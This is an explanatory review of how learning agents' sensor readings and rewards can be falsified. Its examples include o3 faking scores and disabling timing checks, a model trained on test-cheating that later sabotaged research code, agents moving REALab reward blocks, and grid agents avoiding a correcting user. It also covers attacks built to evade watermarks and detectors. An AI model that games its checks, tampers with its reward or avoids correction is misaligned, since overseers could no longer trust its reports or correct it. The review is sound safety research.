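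Fawzi and colleagues show that the right control law can remove this weakness. If the drone always slows down in proportion to its remaining distance, its speed reveals its position, all five sensors respond to every difference, and the tolerance rises to two. But the controller that slows the drone needs the true position, so in their setup it is local and has trustworthy wired sensors, while a distant supervisor receives readings over a vulnerable radio link. This setup would suit a reward program running at the depot, provided the attacker could reach only the radio link.

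A system can fall far short of the half-way limit, as one of their simulations shows. It models an electric power network with 35 sensors, 34 that measure power and one that measures the angle of a generator's rotor. If the rotor sensor gives false readings, nobody can recover the state, even if the other 34 work correctly. The researchers therefore exempted it from attack. Their method then recovered the state in all 200 trials when up to four sensors were false, and in over 90% when up to twelve were.

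The ideal method would find the state that requires the fewest false sensors to explain the readings, but this is computationally intractable in general. Fawzi and colleagues minimise the total size of the discrepancies across all sensors, which is fast to compute. For a single position that every sensor measures once, this gives the median of the readings. Their method can tolerate fewer false sensors than the ideal one. In a random system with 20 sensors, it succeeded in every trial only when fewer than six were false, while the theoretical limit is nine.

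The theorem assumes that the estimator has the exact values of A and C, that uncompromised sensors have no noise, and that the attacker controls the same set of sensors throughout. It allows for motor commands if the estimator has access to them, so the commands could come from a neural network. The drone's motion is harder to fit into the model because air resistance isn't linear and a gust of wind acts like an unrecorded command. Its uncompromised sensors also differ slightly, as the readings of 79, 80 and 81 show, so an attacker can still introduce errors of about that size. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the problem to noisy sensors.

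### Five receivers can count as one

The theorem depends on the number of false sensors, not the number of attackers. If the drone's five sensors are all satellite receivers, one transmitter on the ground can shift all five readings by 20 m. The readings would still agree closely, so comparing them would not reveal the error. Using five receivers protects against the failure of one or two devices, but gives no more protection against this attack than using one.

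Adding more receivers can make the combined reading worse. Suppose the drone has five satellite receivers, a camera that recognises landmarks and a laser scanner that measures the distance to a known building. A spoofer makes all five receivers read 100, while the camera reads 80 and the scanner 81. The median of the seven readings is 100. If the program first combines the five receiver readings into one, the median of 100, 80 and 81 is 81.

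Designers have to group sensors by what could make them fail together, which isn't always obvious from what they measure. A camera and a laser scanner work on different principles, but if both calculate position from the same map, an error in the map makes both position estimates wrong.

### When the agent has only the reward

A learning agent may have no spare sensors to compare, only a reward that may be false in some states. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this problem. The paper predates the work on reward tampering by Everitt and others described earlier. Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, adds a corruption function to the usual states, actions and transitions. In state *s* the true reward is Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

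R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s turns any true reward there into 1, the maximum reading. They measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knows the true rewards from the start.

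Their first theorem shows that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption hides the change, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the first world over t steps. A policy that collects G there collects t − G in the mirror world, where the best possible total is t − m. Its regrets in the two worlds are M − G and G − m, which add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. For the robot, a high reading in the shower might mean that showering is good, or that the sensor is broken and baking cakes is better.

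Any positive result therefore needs an assumption about where the reward can be false. Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers can guarantee the reward is correct in some safe states, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt. These assumptions aren't enough for an agent that learns about each state's reward only by being in that state. For example, the drone's route might have 100 positions with true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. If interference makes position 1 show a reward of 1 and position 100 show 0.01, the agent can't detect the swap from the rewards it observes. The drone hovers at position 1 and gets 0.99 less true reward per step than under the best policy.

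Everitt and colleagues prove that a more careful agent can do just as badly. This agent treats observed rewards as evidence, some of which may be false, and tries to maximise the true reward. But if it has no way to learn which states are corrupt, it still prefers whichever observed value seems most promising, and that value may come from a corrupt state.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

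The swap succeeds because the agent can get evidence about position 1 only while it is there. Everitt and colleagues study decoupled reinforcement learning, in which an agent can learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. They prove that the agent can learn all the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case, at most *q* of the reports are false, so the majority is right. The threshold is the same as for false sensors, except that it counts the states from which the agent observes a reward instead of the sensors.

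For example, suppose there are two states, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. If it receives the same report from both, that state 1 has reward 0 and state 2 has reward 1, the report must be true, because otherwise both states would be corrupt. An ordinary agent receives only a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, so it can't rule out that the true reward is 0 in both states or 1 in both.

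For the drone, cameras along the route could record where it hovered and send the results to the depot by cable. If no interference reaches the depot, it is a safe state, and the drone can learn there that position 1 is worth 0.01. Without a safe state, if two positions were corrupt, the drone would need to be able to check each position's reward from at least five places.

The theorem guarantees success in a finite time, but the time bound in its proof is too large to be a useful estimate. With 100 positions, three possible commands and moves of one position, the bound is about 10¹⁰³ steps. The proof assumes that the drone moves at random, and it counts only sequences of exactly the right commands. A drone that flew to each position deliberately would need far fewer steps.

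The theorem assumes that whether information is corrupt depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. A broken camera at position 1 that sends the same false report everywhere would violate this assumption, as would a person with a mistaken view of what is good. Everitt and colleagues' examples of decoupled information are careful human evaluations and stories that convey human values. Both bring back the human judgement that environment-grounded rewards were supposed to replace. The theorem doesn't require human judgement, and a measuring instrument beside the route would work as well.

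### Choosing at random among good states

When such information isn't available, Everitt and colleagues propose a quantilising agent, an idea they take from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent explores every state, lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ, chooses one of them at random and stays there. If a corrupt state has the highest observed reward, an agent that maximises observed reward will choose it, but a quantilising agent usually won't if many uncorrupted states also reach the threshold.

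With S states and the threshold at δ = 1 − √(q/S), the average regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/S))².

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the guaranteed limit on regret is about 0.06. For the drone with two swapped positions out of 100, the threshold is about 0.86 and the limit is 0.26. The drone chooses among positions 86 to 99 and the corrupt position 1, and its true reward averages 0.86, compared with 0.01 for the maximising drone. When all readings are honest, however, it does worse than the maximising drone, averaging 0.93 instead of 1 and reaching the landing pad only one time in fifteen.

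| Assumption | Does the drone satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| The agent always knows which state it is in | Yes if it steers by landmarks, no if it steers by the spoofed receiver |
| Each state's reward is corrupted in the same way every time | No if the spoofer moves or switches off |
| Only a few states are corrupt | Yes for a weak transmitter near a few positions. A constant 20 m offset falsifies the reward at 99 of the 100 positions |
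| The agent can get from any state to any other | Not after a crash or after dropping the parcel |
| The agent can stay in any state (simple quantilising agent only) | Yes, until the battery runs low |
| States with high true rewards are common (simple quantilising agent only) | Yes if distance is what counts, no if only a completed delivery counts |

The dropped parcel breaks several of these assumptions. If a drone deserves a reward only while it still has its parcel, then each position covers at least two states, one with the parcel and one without, and the observed reward is undeserved in the state without it. At least half the states are therefore corrupt, and choosing at random among the high-reward ones offers little protection. Everitt and colleagues leave false readings of the state itself as an open question.

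They tested the idea in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and between one and four goal tiles worth 0.9. After a million steps, ordinary Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles, it averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantilising agent with a threshold of δ = 0.8 averaged 0.765. With only one goal tile, the same quantilising agent averaged 0.049, far below the roughly 0.45 expected from an even choice between the goal and the corrupt tile. Lowering δ to 0.2 raised this to 0.378. Results varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and keeps to it.

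They also define a version for tasks where the agent can't stay in one state, but it has a weaker guarantee, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

### Checking for recordings with a random watermark

The methods so far use whatever readings arrive, but a system can also disturb its surroundings on purpose and check whether the readings respond. Control engineers developed this idea to counter replay attacks, in which an attacker records a system's sensors during normal operation and plays the recording back to the controller. Comparing the sensors with each other doesn't expose the attack, because every reading in the recording was once genuine. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) mentions real incidents, including the Stuxnet attack on industrial control equipment.

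*Secure control against replay attacks*, a 2009 conference paper by Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, studies a defence called physical watermarking, which adds a small random signal to each command. The controller knows the signal and can predict how the system should respond to it. If an attacker replays old sensor readings, they contain the response to an earlier signal and don't match the prediction.

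Suppose the drone is hovering and randomly adds either +0.1 or −0.1 m/s to its commanded speed each second. Its speed sensor has a typical error of 0.5 m/s, so one reading can't reliably distinguish live data from a recording. But the program can multiply each random addition by the speed reading that follows and average the products. This average should approach 0.01 for live readings and 0 for a recording. After about 400 seconds, the gap between these values is four times the typical random error in the average. Doubling the disturbance to 0.2 m/s cuts the time to about 100 seconds, but quadruples the loss in performance from unsteady flight if that loss grows with the square of the disturbance. To detect a replay this reliably within one 20-second delivery, the drone would have to vary its speed by about 0.45 m/s, almost a tenth of its cruising speed.

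Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best trade-off between detection and control performance when the system's parameters are unknown. Their algorithm estimates the parameters while the system runs, and they prove that its watermark converges to the optimal one. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) adapts the technique to digitally controlled systems whose state changes continuously, and tests detection on a four-rotor drone at different sampling rates. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) creates the watermark by feeding back the system's state after random delays. Agents that learn by trial and error already vary their actions at random to explore, so they may lose some of the same control performance even without a watermark.

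A watermark detects readings that don't respond to the current commands. It misses a spoofer who adds 20 m to every live reading, because those readings still respond to the commands.

### Challenging the sensor

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a method that applies random disturbances to the sensor itself. It is for active sensors, such as radar, ultrasonic rangefinders and laser scanners, which send out energy and measure what comes back. The sensor changes its outgoing signal at random moments, and a genuine reflection changes with it. For example, if a laser scanner skips a pulse and an echo still arrives, the echo came from another source.

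An attacker who notices the missing pulse will try to stop transmitting too. Shoukry and colleagues make no assumption about the attacker's computing power, but point out that no physical transmitter can switch off instantly, so a sensor that checks its input quickly enough catches the remaining signal. They also add a period in which the sensor's signal is weak compared with the background noise, so that the attacker takes longer to notice a change.

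They demonstrate detection on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed in cars, along with an extension that limits the effect of the false signal. They are concerned about spoofing of anti-lock braking systems. In their simulation of a car braking on ice, a false low speed from one rear wheel makes the car skid off the road.

The laser scanner can't measure a distance while it skips a pulse, so frequent challenges leave more gaps in its data. The method also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the sensor or its software, and that the object being measured is trustworthy. It would reject false laser echoes but accept real reflections from a board that somebody placed in front of the drone. It can't protect the drone's satellite receiver, because a passive sensor emits no signal to vary.

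### False observations that follow the normal statistics

All these checks look for something that false readings get wrong. Franzmeyer and colleagues ask what happens when an attacker gets everything right. They let ρ be the probability distribution of everything the agent observes and does in normal operation, and ρ′ the same distribution under attack. An ε-illusory attack reduces the agent's reward as much as possible subject to

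KL(ρ ‖ ρ′) ≤ ε,

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how easily a statistical test could distinguish the two. If it is zero, the attack is a perfect illusory attack, and no test on the agent's observations can do better than guessing.

Their simplest example is a one-step task with two starting states, which occur with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's expected reward from 1 to 0, but also reverses how often each state seems to occur, which the agent can notice. To avoid detection, an attacker can always lie about the rarer state and lie half the time about the more common one. Each state then appears as often as it should, but the attack does less damage, reducing the agent's expected reward only to 1/6.

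The same trade-off applies to the drone. Suppose a gust pushes it 1 m forward or 1 m back each second with equal probability, and the drone corrects its position after each gust. The attacker reports every gust in reverse. When a gust pushes the drone forward, its sensor reports a move back, and the correction carries it another metre forward. The reported flight has exactly the same statistics as a flight without an attack, but after 20 seconds the true position is typically about 9 m off. Over many flights, however, the errors average zero. This is true of any perfectly hidden attack on this drone, because both the real and the reported gusts must average zero, so the attacker can scatter the drones but can't make them all stop at 80 m.

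If there were no wind and the drone always started from the same pad, only the true readings would look normal, so a perfect attack would be impossible. In an earlier version of the paper, Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that perfect illusory attacks are impossible in some environments.

In four simulated control tasks, researchers built perfect attacks by choosing a plausible false starting state and simulating how it would respond to the agent's real actions. These attacks also defeat a watermark, a random signal added to each command, because the simulation responds to that signal too. A watermark works only if the attacker can't see the commands.

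They also trained ε-illusory attacks and compared them with older attacks that limit only the size of each false reading. Two ways of making policies more robust, random smoothing of the readings and training against an adversary, improved results by 61% and 10% when the false readings were small. When the readings could be four times as far off, the improvements fell to 15% and 8%, so the agent needed to detect the attack. A detector tuned to raise false alarms 3% of the time caught the older attacks in nearly every episode but rarely caught the illusory ones. The older attacks did more damage without a detector, but the illusory attacks did the most when the researchers gave attackers no credit for episodes in which they were caught.

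Similarly, ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks recognised the older attacks with high accuracy, but judged illusory attacks unsuspicious almost as often as they did normal operation. The difference was not statistically significant, although with ten participants a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker knows the full true state and has an accurate model of the environment, which makes it far more powerful than a radio spoofer. But the defender in these experiments also has an advantage, because the agent and its detector learned what was normal before any attack began. A drone spoofed from its first training flight has no unspoofed flights for comparison, so even a constant 20 m offset looks normal.

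Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough, and recommend protecting some observation channels against interference. The earlier version of the paper calls these "reality feedback channels". The agent in their model is especially vulnerable because it calculates its reward from the same observations that the attacker falsifies. For the drone, a pressure plate on the landing pad, wired to the depot, could supply a reward that no radio transmitter can change.

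Such a channel doesn't have to operate all the time. If the depot checked the plate on a random tenth of flights, a spoofer who made every flight miss the pad would have about a 10% chance of going undetected for 22 flights. Training only on the checked flights would keep the false rewards out, but the drone would need about ten times as many flights to collect the same experience.

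## Can an agent corrupt the readings that determine its own reward?

An agent that learns by trial and error can falsify a sensor reading without the equipment or motive an attacker needs. Any action that happens to produce a favourable reading earns reward, and learning then makes that action more frequent, whether or not the reading is accurate.

### Three systems that passed their tests

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents without a hand-written reward formula. In one task, a robot hand had to grasp objects. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal, and the training software turned these choices into rewards. All the clips showed the scene from one angle, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object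 while holding nothing. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research, the team solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

People judged the clips, so this reward wasn't environment-grounded. But the mistake came from the camera angle, and a program checking the same images for grasps could have made it too.

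The next case, from the dungeon game NetHack, involved no human judge. In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues gave an agent the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The agent received a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle, plus smaller rewards for on-screen messages that a language model had judged to be signs of progress. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The agent succeeded about 30% of the time according to *Motif*, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues.

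The researchers inspected its games and found that it almost never left the first level. It survived there, often for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed and ate the mold. While a character is hallucinating, the game displays monsters as randomly chosen creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking it until the game happened to display it as the Oracle. The task software checked only what the neighbouring character looked like, so it counted this as success.

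An agent trained on the task's reward alone didn't discover this trick. An agent whose language model had received a slightly reworded prompt didn't use it either, and learned to descend through the dungeon as intended. Klissarov and colleagues also tried repairing the task with one extra condition, which counts success only when the agent isn't hallucinating. Someone had to know about the trick to write that condition. Their method still did well on the repaired task, though with a lower success rate.

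The oldest of the three cases involved real hardware. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythmic signal. The algorithm repeatedly varies a set of designs and keeps those with the best scores. Bird and Layzell deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the rhythm. A circuit scored points for producing any signal, for coming close to 25,000 cycles per second, and for keeping its frequency steady. The test sampled the output for two thousandths of a second, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency.

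One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but when Bird and Layzell connected it to an oscilloscope, which displays a signal over time, they saw its frequency fluctuating rapidly. Dharna and colleagues explain that the circuit was using the metal tracks on its circuit board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, rather than generating a rhythm itself. Some of these waves were steady enough to pass such a short test.

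### What counts as tampering?

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as tampering with its reward input if it changes the relationship between a reading and the task-relevant features of the state beyond the range its designers intended. Some variation in this relationship is normal, since a robot's camera view changes whenever the robot turns its head.

To express this, they add a parameter Θ to the sensor, so that o = O(s; Θ). Θ describes how the sensor currently turns the state into a reading. An action A₁ can then affect the next reward R₂ in two ways:

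- by doing the task: A₁ → S₂ → O₂ → R₂
- by tampering: A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

Their example is a small grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The agent can see only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of a goal area. If it steps on a certain square, a fake diamond appears in one of the four squares it sees and stays in view wherever the agent goes, like a small picture taped to a camera lens.

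To do the task, the agent takes one step up and one right, then stops. This changes S₂, the real position of a diamond. To get the most reward, it instead visits the special square until fake diamonds fill its view, then goes to look at the goal area. This changes Θ₂. The reward program receives only O₂, in which real and fake diamonds look the same.

An arrow means only that one quantity may affect another. The path through Θ therefore shows that an agent might get more reward by tampering, but doesn't prove that a particular agent would.

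The definition also helps to sort the three cases. Everitt and colleagues suggest asking how the reading would change if somebody changed the feature that matters. If the real Oracle walked up to the hallucinating agent, the game would probably display some other creature, so the agent has tampered by breaking the link between the feature and the reading. With the robot hand blocking the view, moving the object into its grip would barely change the picture, so this is also tampering, even though the robot did not touch the camera. The evolved radio is harder to classify. The circuit did nothing to the test equipment, which recorded its output correctly, so the case fits better with what Everitt and colleagues call gaming, in which an agent exploits a badly chosen reward without disturbing the measurement.

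Tampering can deprive the agent of information it needs. An agent with four fake diamonds in its view can't see where the rocks are. If it needs the same readings to find its way and to earn its reward, it has some reason to keep them accurate. It loses that reason if the reward comes from a separate sensor.

The earlier defences against outside attackers can still leave the reward open to tampering by the agent itself. A pressure plate on the landing pad protects the delivery drone's reward from a radio transmitter. But the drone doesn't use the plate to fly, so if it discovered that it could hold the plate down with a stone, it would lose no useful information by doing so. A designer who moves the reward to a separate sensor therefore also has to prevent the agent from tampering with that sensor.

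### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau considered an extreme case of reward-input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined that all of an agent's observations of the world pass through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace any observation with any other.

They then asked what several idealised agents with unlimited computing power would do with the box. An agent designed to maximise reward would program the box to report the highest possible reward for ever. An agent designed to reach a particular goal would make the box show that the agent had reached it. An agent designed to predict its observations correctly would use the box to make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent designed to learn as much as possible about the world would have no use for the box, because false observations would teach it nothing new.

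All the agents that use the box judge their success by observations that have already passed through it. The argument is theoretical: it concerns agents that nobody can build, and it assumes that the box is easy to use. The NetHack agent had to work much harder to get a much less reliable version of the box.

### Rewards stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world, built at DeepMind, for studying tampering. In an ordinary simulator, the reward reaches the agent through a channel that the agent can't touch. In REALab, all feedback instead passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulated world that the agent can push, carry or throw.

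The main type of register consists of a base block and an offset block. The distance between them along one axis represents a number. At each step, a program writes the current reward by positioning the offset block, and the agent's learning algorithm reads the distance.

Suppose the base block is at position 0. To write a reward of 1, the program puts the offset block at position 1. If the agent carries the base block to position −5, the distance between the blocks becomes 6. The program positions the offset block relative to the base block's original position, so every later reward will also be 5 too high. Moving the offset block instead has only a temporary effect, because the program puts it back at the next step.

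The test task is set in a large room scattered with small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which the agent unlocks by standing on a sensor. The researchers compared agents that receive different kinds of feedback through the register, but judged all of them by the apples they actually collected.

| What the program writes in the register | How the agent uses it | What the agent does |
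|---|---|---|
| The latest change in the score | Maximises the total over time | Goes straight to the blocks, carries them off and ignores the apples |
| The action that a trained demonstrator would choose | Copies the action | Collects apples somewhat less well than the demonstrator and leaves the blocks alone |
| An estimate of how good an action is | Chooses the action with the highest immediate reading | Collects apples until it comes close to a block, then picks it up |

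The agent that maximises a total over time will cross the room to reach the blocks, while the agent that considers only the next reading tampers only when a block is within reach. A short effective horizon therefore limits how far an agent will go to tamper, though it also makes a nearby shortcut more attractive relative to a long delivery flight. In theory, the copying agent could have made the demonstrator very easy to copy by fixing the register at one value, but the researchers never saw it do so.

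Kumar and colleagues describe these behaviours without giving success rates. They acknowledge that they can't always tell active tampering from an accident, since an agent may just bump into a block. But they can measure the difference between the number written and the number read, and compare that difference with how well the agent did the task.

The blocks were easy to find, and moving them earned the agents far more reward than any number of apples, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often they would find a more difficult way to tamper. Kumar and colleagues expect tampering to be more likely when the agent is more capable, when single actions have large effects, and when the feedback depends on things the agent has to handle to do its job. In many robotics experiments, the robot can't reach the computer that calculates the reward. But a drone carries its satellite receiver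 on every flight, so any unusual manoeuvre might reveal a way to disrupt it.

They also describe an imaginary trading firm run by an AI whose reward is the firm's net profit. The firm owns many assets that are hard to value, and the AI finds small changes to the accounting software that make the profit look larger. Regularly selling everything would expose the fraud, for instance if assets with a book value of $1 million sold for $10. But frequent sales are expensive, so the firm loses a lot of money before it discovers the problem.

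### Rewarding what the agent believes

In principle, a cleverer reward function could solve the problem without better sensors. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that if any sequences of actions and observations count as good behaviour, some reward function favours exactly those sequences. Everitt and colleagues apply this to the grid with a reward program that keeps a record of everything the agent has done. The program could reward only one step up, one step right and then standing still, so fake diamonds would earn nothing. But a designer who already knows the right sequence of actions can program the agent to follow it, without using a reward function.

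In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed calculating the reward from the agent's belief state instead of the latest reading, a more practical remedy that Everitt and colleagues develop. Many agents maintain a belief state, which summarizes what their past observations and actions imply about the world. It might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal activity of a neural network. With Hibbard's remedy, observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs.

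Suppose the delivery drone discovers that spinning on its launch pad sometimes makes the satellite receiver report 100 m, the position of the goal. A reward based on the reading would immediately rise from 0 to 1. With a belief-based reward, the drone's model first has to weigh the new reading against everything else it knows. The drone has not flown anywhere, so suppose that before it sees the reading, the model gives only a 1% probability to being at the goal and 99% to being on the pad. Let *e* be the probability, according to the model, that a drone spinning on the pad would get a false reading of 100 m. If a drone at the goal always gets this reading, Bayes' rule gives

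P(at the goal | reading of 100 m) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99e).

If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 on the pad, the expected reward equals this probability. Suppose the model has learned that spinning disrupts the receiver half the time, so *e* = 0.5. The drone's expected reward is then about 0.02, so spinning isn't worthwhile. But if the model has *e* = 0.0001, the expected reward is about 0.99. The remedy therefore depends on *e*, the model's estimate of how the agent's own actions affect its sensors. An agent can also exploit other errors in the model.

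The drone can learn the right value of *e* only if later observations expose the error. The reading might return to 0 when the drone stops spinning, or its camera might show that it is still on the pad. The grid agent's observations can also expose the error, since it sees the diamonds accurately at first and can later clear the fakes from its view. But if the drone's receiver stayed wrong permanently and it had no other sensors, a model that predicted a reading of 100 m at every step would always be right. Training the model to predict observations would not require it to track the drone's real position.

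A reward program that reads an agent's beliefs can misinterpret them even when they are accurate. Everitt and colleagues imagine one model that represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1) and another that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If further training changes the agent's model from the first to the second, a fixed reward program will start rewarding the opposite behaviour. In a neural network, the belief state may be a long list of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. An agent might then earn reward by getting into belief states that the program misreads.

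The agent may also interfere with its own model. If it foresees that retraining would change what it later pursues, it may have a reason to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that this reason disappears if the agent plans as though its present model will determine all its future actions, provided that the reward program stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

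### Do capable agents seek reward?

These remedies are most useful for agents that would tamper if they could. Researchers disagree about whether capable agents would.

In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that advanced agents would interfere with the readings that determine their reward. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. After some experience, the agent has two explanations that fit all its past rewards. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera reads.

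The agent can test which explanation is right by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the second explanation is right, and the agent's best plan is to keep the card there and stop anyone from removing it. Cohen and colleagues assume, among other things, that the agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses, has no strong built-in preference for the explanation its designers intended, and loses little by running the test.

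The delivery drone loses little by testing whether spinning on the pad earns reward. With γ = 0.99, delivering without trying the trick has a discounted return of about 90.1. If the drone first spins for a second and nothing happens, it delivers a second late and the return falls to 89.2. If the trick works from the first second, the return is 100. A drone that maximises its expected return will therefore try the trick if it estimates the chance of success at more than about 8%.

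Alex Turner rejects the idea that training normally produces such an agent, in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a simple version of policy-gradient learning, a common family of methods, each action changes the numbers θ in the policy's network in proportion to

G · ∇ log π(a | o),

where G is the return that followed the action and the other factor is the direction of change that makes this action more likely after this observation. The reward affects only the size and sign of the adjustment. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent reward, let alone to plan for it. A drone that has earned its rewards by flying to landing pads has strengthened whatever computations took it to landing pads. It might understand perfectly well that spinning would produce a higher number and still have no inclination to spin. Turner doesn't claim that an agent could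 never come to pursue reward, only that this doesn't follow from the fact that reward trained it.

Byrnes takes a position between these two. He expects learning agents to want the things in the world that have tended to come just before reward. If an agent gets a reward whenever somebody presses a red button, it will probably want the button pressed and may seize control of it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the button's wire, even if it knows how the button works. But if it ever does short-circuit the wire, the large reward will change what it wants, and it will do so again. He compares this to people who avoid addictive drugs because they know what would happen if they tried them.

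The disagreement is about how the agent evaluates a plan it has never tried. Cohen and colleagues' agent predicts how much reward the plan would bring. Turner's agent uses preferences that earlier rewards have shaped, and these may give tampering no value. Under both accounts, an agent that gained reward by tampering in training will tamper again, so the behavior of the NetHack and REALab agents doesn't show which account is right.

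The difference matters to a designer who can protect a sensor only for a limited time. If Turner is right, a drone that never gets a false reading in training might not tamper with the sensor after the protection ends, but if Cohen and colleagues are right, the protection has to last as long as the drone does. Even Turner's account gives limited reassurance about agents that keep learning after deployment, as Silver and Sutton envisage, because one accidental success at corrupting a reading could teach them to repeat it.

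### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports cheating by language models that write and run code. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast routine for a graphics processor. The model's code found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. It also disabled a synchronisation step on which the timing depended, so the measured time was false. METR found cheating in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks, where the model could generally see how the scoring worked, but in under 1% of runs on a larger set of other tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched what the user wanted, it answered no every time.

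This makes it unlikely that the model acted as it did because it didn't know what its designers wanted. It doesn't establish that the model was pursuing reward as a goal. Similar tricks may have succeeded during its training, in which case Turner's account would predict the same behaviour. The instructions also stated that a program would score the model's work.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where these tricks worked. One trick ends the test program early with a signal that means success, so the reward program records a pass for tests that never finished. The model learned to cheat, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to the tests, for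 instance by trying to sabotage research code. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

If the model had simply acquired reward as its goal, changing the instructions shouldn't have affected its behavior elsewhere so much. The result fits better with Turner's view that a reward's effect depends on what the agent was doing when the reward arrived, and on how the agent represented what it was doing. But Anthropic's model had learned from a vast amount of human writing before this training began. Byrnes warned in 2025 that language models get most of their tendencies from such text, whereas he, like Silver and Sutton, is concerned with agents that learn mainly from reward.

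Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent's ability matters. The NetHack trick had been available to every earlier agent, but none had found it. Klissarov and colleagues' agent was better at surviving and exploring, so it reached parts of the game that the others never did. If no agent has yet fooled a sensor, the reason may therefore be that the agents were too weak. This is consistent with both accounts, since better exploration gives an agent more chances to stumble on a trick, and better planning lets it foresee one.

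### Can users correct the reward?

Silver and Sutton propose correcting a badly chosen reward by letting the user's satisfaction adjust the reward network over time. Their stated aim is an AI that people can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they want. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they also expect slow real-world constraints, such as medical studies, to hold back reckless progress.

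Leike and colleagues worked out a similar scheme in more detail, in which the user's feedback trains a reward model while the agent learns from that model's rewards. They assume that a system can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that people usually find it easier to judge an outcome than to produce it. The robot hand shows a weakness of such schemes, because the feedback itself rewarded the false grasp, but also a strength, because the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it by changing what the judges could see.

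Byrnes accepts that this kind of repair works today. Researchers run the agent, see it do something unwanted, adjust the reward and run it again. He expects the method to fail for agents capable enough to copy themselves to another computer or edit their own reward function, because a correction after such an act comes too late. He adds that if the user's approval is part of the reward, an agent can raise its reward by pressuring the user to approve. One reply is that an agent is at first too weak to pressure anyone, and that its preferences will have settled by the time it is strong enough. This reply relies on something like Turner's account of training, and it assumes that the settled preferences are the right ones.

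In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the outcome depends on how the agent plans. The agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards it for collecting rocks. If the agent walks past a user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on squares that change the function directly.

- An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the function to pay for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both.
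- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that also judges by its present function, but plans as though no correction will ever come, has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

Silver and Sutton don't specify which of these their agents would resemble. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some standard algorithms, including Q-learning, may naturally plan as though no correction will come, so the good outcome may not require an unusual design. *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes the more basic objection that Silver and Sutton don't explain how the system would choose which observations to reward, or which should take priority when two conflict.

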